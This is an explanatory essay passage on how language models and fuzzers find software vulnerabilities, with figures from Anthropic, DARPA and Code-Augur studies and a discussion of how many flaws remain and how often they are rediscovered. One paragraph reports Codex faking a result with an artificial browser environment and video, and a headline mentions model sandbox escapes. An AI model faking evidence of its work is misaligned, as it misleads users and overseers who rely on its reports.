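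Chin and colleagues also report that the curl project closed its bug bounty program after unconfirmed AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. A report with a witness that demonstrates the flaw saves maintainers much of the reviewing, though they still have to decide whether the bug matters and how to fix it.

DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real-world software. By the program's end in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Since then, Team Atlanta has found flaws in U-Boot, which starts up many small devices, and 42-b3yond-6ug has found flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let attackers disable equipment used in critical infrastructure. Theori's current system, Xint, has found vulnerabilities in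 the database PostgreSQL, the Python language and the kernel of Apple's operating systems.

These discoveries largely answer the worry that the systems could find only planted flaws, although the teams had to modify the systems first. The contest versions had produced data for a scoring program, while the new versions had to write reports that people could read and handle a wider range of software. Cybersecurity Dive gives no total cost for the 83 vulnerabilities, so it is hard to say whether natural flaws cost more to find than planted ones. For comparison, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 confirmed vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel from a single run in 2026 that cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability, including the patches.

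Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five such organizations when its researcher Tyler Nighswander spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. Some were satisfied with their own security staff, and others wanted to use the tools but could not get permission. Many also run customized equipment on which patches are hard to test or install, so a flaw that an AI system finds and fixes in a few hours may remain on their machines for much longer.

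## Language models that find flaws by reading code

Several finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used language models mainly to help fuzzers. By early 2026, models could find flaws in heavily tested software when given little more than its source code and the ability to run it. Much like a human auditor, the model reads some code, guesses at a rule that the programmer relied on but never wrote down, looks for an input that breaks the rule, and runs the program on that input.

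CGIF, a library for GIF images, contained a flaw of this kind. LZW, the compression method used in GIF files, sometimes makes an image larger, which a programmer might not expect. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found that such an image could make CGIF write past the end of a buffer. According to SC Media, Anthropic said that confirming the flaw took an understanding of LZW and a specific sequence of steps that traditional fuzzing could not achieve. A fuzzer can in principle produce any file, but nothing steers it toward images that compress badly.

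Models also use a project's past changes to look for flaws. Axios reports in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) that Opus 4.6 turned to the change history of Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript documents, after fuzzing and manual analysis found nothing. A past fix points to a rule that somebody once broke, and Anthropic describes the model using old fixes to look for similar bugs that nobody had addressed.

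Chance still plays a part, because two runs of the same model on the same code can produce different guesses about what might be wrong. But one good guess can lead to a flaw that a fuzzer might find only after sampling billions of inputs.

### Why an unreliable guesser is useful

If 19 out of 20 possible flaws a model identifies were not real, people who had to check them by hand would soon stop reading its reports. A model that can run the program can test all 20 and report only the one for which it has a witness, so most of its mistakes take up computing time rather than people's attention.

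This works best for memory errors, because AddressSanitizer turns them into crashes that anyone can reproduce. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 112 bugs in Firefox, all of them real. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, describes receiving 372 reports with reproduction steps from a later Anthropic model and spotting no false positives in that batch (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*).

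However, the check has to be outside the model's control. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, danluu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex named a change and supplied a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. danluu tried to reproduce this by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

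Flaws that cause no crash are harder to confirm. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers rules from Python code and its documentation, then tests them on many generated inputs. For example, it might infer that decoding an encoded message should return the original. If a test fails, either the code is wrong or the model inferred a rule the programmers never intended. The agent reported hundreds of potential bugs in libraries such as NumPy and pandas, and Anthropic says people carefully reviewed each one to avoid sending maintainers false reports.

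### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it initially gave only to selected partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations. Carlini and colleagues say the model's abilities to find and exploit flaws came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from explicit training for those tasks.

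The team put a program and its source code on an isolated system and ran the model there through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model work with files and run commands. They essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, tested them and reported either a flaw with a witness or no flaw. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the team assigned each copy of the model a different file. Another copy had first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the team started with the highest-rated files. A final copy read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important.

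The oldest flaw they describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. The code that tracks which data another computer has acknowledged receiving failed to check one end of a range. A later step relied on a number never being both below one limit and above another. But the numbers in this code wrap around, like the hours on a clock, so a value far enough outside the expected range made both comparisons true and crashed the machine. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way. The missing check was normally harmless by itself, so a reader had to connect it with the later step to see the danger.

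Carlini and colleagues made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total. These runs produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The total is a better guide to the cost of a search.

They also describe a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each position, where 65,535 means that no slice does. Real frames have only a handful of slices, but in a frame with more than 65,000, one slice is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. Automated tests had executed the faulty line five million times without revealing the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Coverage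 feedback does little to help a fuzzer find the flaw, because each additional slice runs much the same code. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and also found several other important flaws.

Neither example gives an attacker control of a machine. The OpenBSD flaw only causes crashes, and Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. They also found a stray memory write in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates customers' programs on shared cloud computers. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but such languages usually let programmers bypass the checks where code must deal directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

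In a broader test, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects that Google already fuzzes through OSS-Fuzz. Opus 4.6 caused a basic crash in 150 to 175 cases and a somewhat more serious one in about 100. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes across those two categories, and in ten cases it took complete control of a fully patched program.

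### Doubts about the announcement

Anthropic published almost no details of the thousands of serious flaws it claimed to have found, because developers had patched fewer than 1% of them at the time. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some of their claims hard to verify, so they published cryptographic hashes of their reports as a partial remedy. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that the same document existed in April. Until then, the hash gives outsiders no evidence that the flaw is real.

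The estimate of how many flaws were serious is based on 198 reports that hired experts reviewed. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, if the ratings are as accurate for the remaining reports, they have over a thousand further critical vulnerabilities. But they normally sent the most severe findings to the experts first, so the 198 may not be typical.

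*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on a developer's blog called *I've done some things*, raises a different objection. Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos because of the danger, but the developer suspects it was simply too expensive to offer widely. To test how special Mythos was, the developer asked other models to look for nine flaws it had found. Several models could identify every flaw if pointed directly at it, so for these nine, at least, the hard part was knowing where to look.

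SRLabs, a security consultancy, questions whether report counts measure success, because a report does little good if the fix never reaches users or if maintainers disagree about the flaw's severity. SRLabs also says that in its audits, almost everything AI tools produce still needs expert review, and the tools have difficulty inferring the rules a system is supposed to obey.

Evidence from people who had to fix the bugs supports the claim that Mythos finds many real flaws. In a ProPublica story republished on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page in August 2026, a Microsoft engineer asks at an internal meeting whether Mythos lived up to Anthropic's claims, and a manager answers "Yes". A slide at the meeting listed 90 critical and 141 important bugs that the model had found in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. Microsoft was one of Anthropic's partners, but the manager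 was speaking to colleagues who had to do the repairs and had little reason to exaggerate. The story doesn't show why Anthropic withheld the model, or whether other models would have found the same flaws with comparable effort.

### Flaws that produce wrong answers

Software has a logic bug when it breaks a rule about what it is supposed to do. For example, a database may return the wrong rows without crashing or making a stray read. Some logic bugs are also vulnerabilities. To find them automatically, a tool needs an oracle, a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, but logic bugs have no general oracle comparable to AddressSanitizer.

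Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. In code review, the model reads the source for possible bugs and tests them. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to show step by step that the code always obeys a rule, and each step that fails suggests a bug. The other two combine a model with fuzzing or symbolic execution.

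*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test, which used 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each bug was fixed and ran each method three times per bug. In each run the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs, which the researchers scored only afterwards. An input counted if the fixed and unfixed versions of the program gave different results on it. In a second round, the researchers also told the model which rule the code broke.

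| Method | Bugs found from source code alone | Bugs found with the broken rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 | 1 |

The difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance, but the gap between the two reading methods and the other two is too large to be explained that way. In the second round of the symbolic execution trial, the model identified 13 bugs while reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them. The engine was the bottleneck, as it often was when Granberry and colleagues tested CrossHair on web applications.

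The large improvement in the second round suggests that finding the right rule is harder for the model than breaking it. This partly supports SRLabs, since even a very capable model missed about half of the bugs when it had to work out the rules itself. However, the hint also revealed that the code broke this particular rule. Ordinary documentation would not reveal that, so writing down all of a project's rules would probably help the model less than the second round suggests.

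Newer models found more of the 21 bugs when the researchers had nine models review code without hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported that it was also better at finding vulnerabilities in the company's own tests, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

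All 21 bugs were public, so the models' training data could have included descriptions of them. To check, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any source code. A model that can still describe a bug may have memorized it. But this check can miss memorized information that a model would reproduce only when shown the code, so previously unreported bugs are safer evidence of ability.

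*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark runs turned up 316 other bugs, of which 189 were already known or fixed. In separate searches, code review found a flaw in macOS that let users gain extra privileges, and another in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. Informal proofs found more than 100 bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. The verifier is intended to be a sound analysis that inspects small programs and lets the kernel run only safe ones. Each of these bugs could make it accept a program it should reject.

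The same approach found a five-line program in Rust, a memory-safe language, that reads memory after the program has released it. The compiler should have rejected the program, but it had accepted such code for more than seven years. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert and asked expert Rust developers to check the example before reporting it. Anthropic describes the Rust findings as bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the usual sense, though they could let memory errors into code that looks safe. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that full formal proofs can expose bugs in a similar way.

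### Writing the guesses into the program

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about fuzzing. It starts from a weakness in the usual method, which tests only the code that the model suspects. If the model wrongly judges some code safe, that code goes untested, and nobody learns what the judgment was based on.

Their system, Code-Augur, makes the model write down its reason as an assertion, a line that raises an alarm if a stated condition is false. A fuzzer then tries to trigger the alarm. If it succeeds, the model examines the input to decide whether the code has a real flaw or the condition was wrong. If the condition was wrong, the model corrects it and the fuzzer tries again.

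One example comes from Little CMS, a color management library used in the AI Cyber Challenge. It stores two descriptions of the same pixels, which must agree on the number of color channels. The code compares the two numbers, but one special setting skips the comparison. A model may well miss this and accept the check as sufficient. A file can then specify 13 channels where the other description has one, and the program later reads past the end of a four-byte buffer. The mismatch causes no error when it first arises, but an assertion that the two numbers are equal lets the fuzzer detect it at once, without finding an input that also leads to the crash. For many numerical conditions, Code-Augur also measures how close an input came to violating the assertion and gives this to the fuzzer as feedback, much as splitting a comparison into bytes lets a fuzzer detect partial matches.

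Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Atlantis, the contest winner, and with Claude Code, which served as the agent working alone. They used 39 known flaws from the contest and 24 that a public database, OSV, had recorded between February and April 2026. Each tool had four hours and up to $100 of model usage per task, and had to supply a witness. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

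| | Code-Augur | Claude Code | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest flaws found again, of 39 | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Other flaws in the contest programs | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| OSV flaws found again, of 24 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Other flaws in the OSV programs | 50 | 26 | 20 |
| Average model cost per audit | $45.41 | $16.04 | $73.90 |

Atlantis could not run on two of the OSV programs, which contained two of the 24 known flaws. Counting known and other flaws together, Code-Augur found 34% more than Claude Code on the contest programs and 61% more on the OSV programs. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gains were 41% and 157%.

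These gains come entirely from the additional flaws. With Sonnet, Claude Code found 42 known flaws and Code-Augur found 41. The advantage on the OSV programs also depends heavily on gpsd, a program that handles data from satellite navigation receivers. Code-Augur found 37 of its 50 additional flaws in gpsd, while Claude Code found no additional flaws there. The test used four versions of gpsd, so some flaws may be counted more than once. Without gpsd, Claude Code found 26 additional flaws and Code-Augur found 13, although 24 of Claude Code's 26 were in a single library for 3D models. Across both language models, Code-Augur found additional flaws in 12 of the 13 OSV program versions and Claude Code in five, which is better evidence of a general advantage than the totals.

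Luo and colleagues then ran Code-Augur on other widely used projects and found 22 previously unknown flaws, 16 of which the developers have fixed or confirmed. Half were in gpsd again. Several of the others were logic bugs, including two that let users of the network tool chisel bypass its access rules. These caused no crash that could confirm them, so the researchers checked each one by hand.

### Why the two studies disagree about fuzzing

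Much of the disagreement arises because the two evaluations counted different kinds of flaw. Code-Augur's benchmarks counted only flaws that caused a failure the fuzzer could detect, usually a memory error. Anthropic chose bugs that produce wrong answers. A fuzzer can trigger such a bug while running millions of queries on SQLite without detecting which answers are wrong.

A fuzzer can find logic bugs if it has an oracle, which is a way to check whether the program's output is correct. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) discusses a bug in Rust's library for searching text with patterns, where one search returned only the last letter of a four-letter match. Another programmer's general fuzzer had missed it. The usual remedy is to compare the program's answers with those of a simpler, slower version. A small fuzzer that matklad wrote found a different bug first and then this one. Matklad admits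 that this is weak evidence, having already known what to look for.

Anthropic's fuzzing method found only one of 21 bugs even when the researchers supplied the rule that the bug violated, so having an oracle does not fully explain Code-Augur's results. Code-Augur may do better because it places its rules at many points inside the program, guides the fuzzer toward breaking them, and has the model investigate each violation. In the Little CMS example, the fuzzer only has to expose a mismatch, and the model can then work out how it leads to a crash.

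The studies also measured different things. Anthropic counted how many of 21 particular bugs each method could find again. Code-Augur did no better than Claude Code on that kind of task either. It did better when any flaw in the program counted, and even then it found more flaws by reading the code than by any other method. With Sonnet, code review found 54 of its 117 flaws, broken assertions led to 45 and ordinary fuzzing found 18.

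Finally, Anthropic used a much stronger model. A stronger model might notice exceptions that a weaker one would miss without a fuzzer, which would make adding a fuzzer less useful as models improve. If anything, Luo and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Broken assertions led to 45 flaws with Sonnet but an average of only 30 with DeepSeek, which had trouble keeping track of the rules it had set. Running Code-Augur with Mythos 5 on both sets of flaws would test this directly.

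### The cost of the next flaw

Böhme and Falk found that fuzzing needs exponentially more inputs to find each additional flaw. Models might avoid this exponential growth, or they might only find more flaws at first and then face the same growth. If each run of a model has a fixed chance of finding each flaw, the fuzzing formula applies to models too, with runs in place of inputs. If each flaw is also ten times harder to find than the one before, as in the fuzzing example, increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 10,000 finds about one more flaw. At $20 a run, roughly the average in the OpenBSD search, the 9,000 extra runs cost $180,000.

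Reading code can greatly improve the odds of finding a flaw. Five million executions of the faulty line in FFmpeg had not revealed its flaw, but a few hundred runs of a model were enough to find it. Even with this large head start, further searching may still bring the same diminishing returns.

Models could do better than the formula in one respect, because finding one flaw can make the next easier to find. In gpsd, Code-Augur wrote down the rule that a receiver cannot report more satellites than it has channels, which the program set at 184. More than ten parts of gpsd copied the number of satellites from incoming data, so this one rule exposed a family of related flaws. The developers' first fix protected only one place that used the number, and they needed four months to deal with the rest. They also found that one genuine receiver could exceed 184, so they raised the limit to 230. If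 a fuzzer draws inputs with fixed probabilities, a crash does not make the next flaw easier to find. But once a model has no new rules to propose, further runs may add very little until someone provides a better model or another tool.

The published figures do not show when that happens. Carlini and colleagues report only the total cost and an approximate number of findings for each search, and a single total cannot show how findings grew with spending. For example, if exactly one of 1,000 runs found the OpenBSD flaw, the chance per run could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000, so finding it again might cost a few thousand dollars or several hundred thousand. This range assumes that all runs had the same chance, although the team had directed them at different files.

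The gain from one model to the next is better documented. With one run per entry point, Mythos Preview caused far more crashes than Opus 4.6, and the scores on the 21 logic bugs rose from one to 15. After the maintainer of radare2 had fixed all the bugs that an OpenAI tool found early in 2026, Anthropic's scanner still produced its 372 reports in the autumn, though some of those bugs may have been in newer code. So when one model finds few new bugs, another may still find many in the same code.

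*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on Code-Augur, argues that relying on agents alone for million-line projects is "financially and computationally unsustainable". Luo and colleagues' figures do not support this for the programs they tested. With Sonnet, Code-Augur found about one and a half times as many flaws as Claude Code but cost nearly three times as much, or about twice as much per flaw. One would expect this if the additional flaws were harder to find, but the two tools search differently, so the comparison does not show how cost rises as a single tool finds more flaws. Switching to the cheaper model mattered more than switching tools. Code-Augur with DeepSeek found more flaws than Claude Code with Sonnet, for $2.19 an audit.

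A direct measurement would involve running one model thousands of times on an unchanged copy of a program and counting the distinct flaws found after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs. It should also include the cost of human checking, which is not part of the model bills and can be considerable for logic bugs. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would show whether better models slow the rise in the cost of finding each new flaw or only delay it.

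## How many flaws remain and how often two parties find the same one

Better search tools find flaws sooner, but how much that improves security depends on how many others remain. Researchers call flaws sparse if few remain and dense if many do. Density here means the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities in a piece of software relative to the rate at which people remove them, so a thousand flaws are sparse if developers fix 500 a year and dense if they fix five.

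### Few flaws or many

The question became prominent in 2014, during a debate about whether the US government should disclose the flaws it found or keep them for spying. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Schneier (2014) wrote that whether to disclose depends on how vulnerabilities are distributed. If they are sparse, every repair helps, even when the Chinese government already knows about the flaw, because the repair stops China from using it. Schneier thought they were probably plentiful. In that case, according to a longer passage that the legal site Lawfare quotes, the United States and China will mostly find different flaws, so fixing the American finds would leave most of the Chinese stock intact.

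Geer (2014), in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a keynote at that year's Black Hat security conference, was more hopeful. Geer argued that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but has no detectable value if there are six thousand. Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy up the world's supply. Threatpost reported that the government would pay ten times any competing bid and then make the flaws public, which would "zero the inventory of cyberweapons". If flaws were dense, sellers and attackers could always find more, and the government would pay forever without disarming anyone.

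General figures about code quality do not establish how many flaws remain in a program. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth as many after thorough review. For a library the size of OpenSSL at the time of Heartbleed, about 600,000 lines, these estimates imply 18 to 1,200 bugs after review, only some of which would be vulnerabilities.

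### From the halting problem to an unlimited supply

Spring tries to answer the question with theory instead. Spring imagines a function that takes a program, an input and a number *i*, and returns 1 if the program's state number *i* is secure and 2 if not. Spring reasons that defining this function for every program would require knowing how many states each program passes through, and therefore whether it ever stops. No algorithm can determine that, so no algorithm can compute the function. Spring concludes that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

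The conclusion doesn't follow, partly because Spring treats "undecidable" as another word for "uncountable". A set is countable if it is small enough for its members to fit into a single list, possibly an endless one, in which each member appears at some position. A set is decidable if an algorithm can always determine whether something belongs to it. The programs that eventually stop are countable, because all programs can be listed in order of length, but no algorithm can decide which ones they are. The inputs that trigger flaws in a program are always countable, because all finite inputs are.

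Undecidability doesn't imply that flaws are numerous. Each program *t* in the earlier proof about stray reads has one flaw if another program finishes and none otherwise, yet no algorithm can determine which is the case for every *t*.

Spring's function also labels states, whereas developers repair flaws. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever has infinitely many states, but none of them has to break a security rule. A single flaw can produce a huge number of bad states. Attackers could trigger Heartbleed with many different false lengths, for example, and one added check stopped all of them.

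Spring makes a similar leap about how programs check their input. No algorithm can verify such checks for all programs in a general-purpose language, and Spring infers that every program in such a language has undiscovered errors in its input checks. But a programmer can easily write a C program that reads one character and accepts only "y" or "n", and can prove it correct. The inference doesn't follow from the astronomical number of states in a real machine either, since that number only prevents people from checking the states one by one.

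Parts of Spring's argument still hold. A company that has stopped finding flaws cannot conclude that none are left. A change of security policy can turn acceptable behavior into a vulnerability even if the code stays the same. Spring also argues that as flaws get harder to find, their price should rise until searching is worthwhile again. The paper's practical advice is to favor fast patching and systems that keep working under attack. This is good advice even if the supply of flaws is limited, as long as they are numerous compared with the rate of repair, which researchers have to measure.

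### Two measurements of rediscovery

One way to investigate the density of flaws is to measure the rediscovery rate, which is the share of flaws found by one party that another party independently finds within a given time. If a program has 1,000 flaws and a rival finds 50 of them at random each year, the chance that the rival finds a particular flaw within a year is 5%. If the program has 10,000 flaws, the chance is 0.5%.

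Heartbleed is a famous case of rediscovery. It had been in OpenSSL for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. To learn how common this is, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, went through the records of four open-source projects. They selected flaws of high or critical severity, and medium ones too for OpenSSL, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it:

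| Software | Period | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| **All four** | | **2,679** | **340** | **12.7%** |

Earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 9%. The table shows corrected figures from October 2017. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the version published that July. Many of Chrome's supposed duplicates had come from Google's own automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

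The method misses many rediscoveries. People rarely report a flaw that is already public, so the researchers could observe duplicates only between the first report and the announcement of a patch. For open-source projects that period can be as short as seven days, according to someone affiliated with OpenSSL. Record keeping was also poor. OpenSSL credits only Mehta with finding Heartbleed, so the best-known rediscovery is not one of the two in the table. On the other hand, the finders were not fully independent. They read about one another's discoveries and then searched the same part of the program, which raises the rate of rediscovery.

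Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that their finders had kept secret. A company in the zero-day business, which they call BUSBY, gave them data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. About 40% of the underlying flaws became public over the whole period. To model an organization that regularly removes exploits from its stock once their flaws are public, they also divided the 14 years into intervals and calculated what share of the stock outsiders discovered and disclosed in each. The median was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. They estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average before outsiders disclose its flaw.

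The blogger hboeck finds these data hardly trustworthy because readers know almost nothing about the company that supplied them. Outsiders cannot check whether the company's exploits resemble those that governments hold.

### Why the rates differ

Within 90 days, outsiders had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with RAND's figure of 0.87%.

Some of the gap comes from RAND's use of medians. The share of flaws that became public varied widely from one interval to the next, and a median gives little weight to the worst intervals. With 30-day intervals the median was zero, even though flaws did become public. RAND's own survival analysis implies a much higher risk. It assumes that the risk stays constant over time, so with an average life of 6.9 years, the chance that outsiders disclose a flaw within one year is

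$$1 - e^{-1/6.9} \approx 13.5\%,$$

and within 90 days it is about 3.5%. The finding that a quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half also fits poorly with an annual risk below 6%. The survival analysis covers only 127 of the exploits, which may account for part of the discrepancy. Still, its yearly figure is within the range that Herr and colleagues report. Its 90-day figure is about four times the median, though well below theirs.

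The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences between the flaws. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could exploit, and about 60% of their exploits were for closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied popular open-source programs whose makers pay for reports, which attracts many people to the same code. Ablon and Bogart suggest that methods matter too, since fuzzing often finds different flaws than manual analysis does. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Perhaps the sellers used more common methods, or had sold the same exploits to others.

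Severity may also matter. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programs, told Herr and colleagues that its rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for those one level below. Herr and colleagues' short observation period cannot explain why they found higher rates than RAND, because it makes their rates too low.

Neither study measures how often foreign spies secretly rediscover flaws, which is what most worries critics of government secrecy. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's study, which measured how often flaws became public. (The VEP is the process by which the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw.) A leak of hacking tools from the National Security Agency provides limited evidence about rediscovery. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already discovered one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak,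 which had led to a patch. They caution against treating this as a 20% rate, since nobody outside the agency knows how many vulnerabilities it held.

A low rediscovery rate is also ambiguous evidence of how dense flaws are. Ablon and Bogart observe that two parties may rarely find the same flaw because there are so many, or because each one is very hard to find.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

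If both parties publish their lists, one can go further and estimate the total. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws in a program and another finds 150, with 30 on both lists. If the second team's finds are a random sample of all the flaws, the first team has found about 30/150, or 20%, of the total. Since that team found 200, the total is about 1,000. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ finds and $m$ in common, the estimate is

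$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Together the teams have found 320 different flaws, so about 680 remain.

But the formula assumes that the two searches are independent, which Spring doubts. When they are not, the estimate is usually too low. Suppose the program has 1,000 flaws, of which 200 are easy to find with the tools both teams use and 800 are hard. The first team finds 160 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and the second finds 110 easy ones and 40 hard ones. The lists are as long as before, but the teams should now share about 88 easy flaws and two hard ones. The formula gives $200 \times 150 / 90$, or about 333, which is a third of the true number.

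The teams did not need to communicate for this to happen. It is enough that the flaws one team is likely to find are also the ones the other is likely to find. If the average chances of finding a flaw are $\bar a$ for one team and $\bar b$ for the other, and $c$ is the covariance between their chances across all flaws, the formula gives roughly

$$N \times \frac{\bar a \bar b}{\bar a \bar b + c}.$$

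In the example, $\bar a \bar b$ is 0.03 and $c$ is 0.06, which gives the factor of one third. When $c$ is negative, the estimate is too high. If one team studies only the image code and the other only the network code, they will find no flaws in common, however few there are, and the formula will divide by zero.

The overlap that distorts the estimate also helps the defender. Suppose the first team repairs every flaw it finds, and the second team consists of attackers who would otherwise find 150. If the attackers found flaws at random, the repairs would remove only 30 of those 150. Because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, the repairs remove 90. A defender who uses the attackers' tools before they do can therefore remove many of the flaws they would find while fixing only a fifth of all flaws. The attackers would still have 60 left, though, and may need only one.

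### Duplicate reports in Linux

In 2026, language models gave many people nearly the same search tool at once. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, described the effect on its security team in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in April. Two years earlier, the team had received two or three reports a week. The number then rose to about ten a week, but the additional reports were worthless and written by AI. Since the start of 2026, the team had received five to ten reports a day, and most were correct. It was also getting duplicates every day, which had never happened before.

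In an email to other kernel developers in May, Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*) counted about one duplicate report a day over the previous week and said that some bugs had two duplicates. Tarreau had also asked a local model to search all of the kernel's networking code for one class of bug. Without any hint, it found a bug that someone else had recently published. Tarreau concluded that if one person's model can find a flaw, somebody else will probably find it too, and may already be exploiting it.

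The maintainers changed their rules accordingly. Tarreau drafted new guidance telling people to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". The guidance also includes a request not to publish the input or program that triggers the bug. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, approved the wording (greg k-h, 2026). Later that month Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. People who report to a private list cannot see what others have already sent, so maintainers spent their time pointing them to fixes that were weeks old.

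If reports were still arriving at the April rate, one duplicate a day would be 10% to 20% of them. The rates in *Taking Stock* are about the same, but Herr and colleagues counted duplicates that arrived up to several months after the first report. Duplicate reports in Linux seem to arrive much sooner.

The duplicate reports are weak evidence that the kernel was running out of flaws, because the reporters used similar models on the same code, and that kind of overlap makes the total look too small. OpenAI also confirmed hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single run on the kernel, which suggests that it still had many. The duplicates are better evidence that secrecy is losing its value. A flaw that any subscriber to a public model can find is unlikely to stay secret for close to the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart estimated. Flaws that public models can't find may still stay secret that long,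 and repeating the RAND study with exploits from 2026 would show how many do.

### Firefox and the claim that flaws are finite

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, offers the most optimistic view of the new tools. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 148 fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. In April 2026, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in an initial evaluation with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla says that in 2025 even one such bug in a well-protected program would have been a red alert. Mozilla still concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

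Mozilla argues that fuzzers used to miss flaws that an expert could find by reading the code, so an attacker could spend months of expert work finding one flaw and expect the defenders to have missed it. Mozilla has found no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview cannot, so it says the model closes this gap between machines and people. The model also has not found anything that an elite human researcher could not have found. This is one reason Mozilla doubts that future models will discover entirely new kinds of flaw. Another is that its developers wrote Firefox in modules so that people could reason about it.

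The number of flaws is almost certainly finite, at least for a fixed version of Firefox and a fixed security policy, because a finite program has only so many places to repair. That number can still be very large. The jump from 22 to 271 shows that one model's results are a poor guide to what a better model would find in largely the same code. The flaws that Mythos Preview found also cannot show whether there are others that neither people nor this model would notice.

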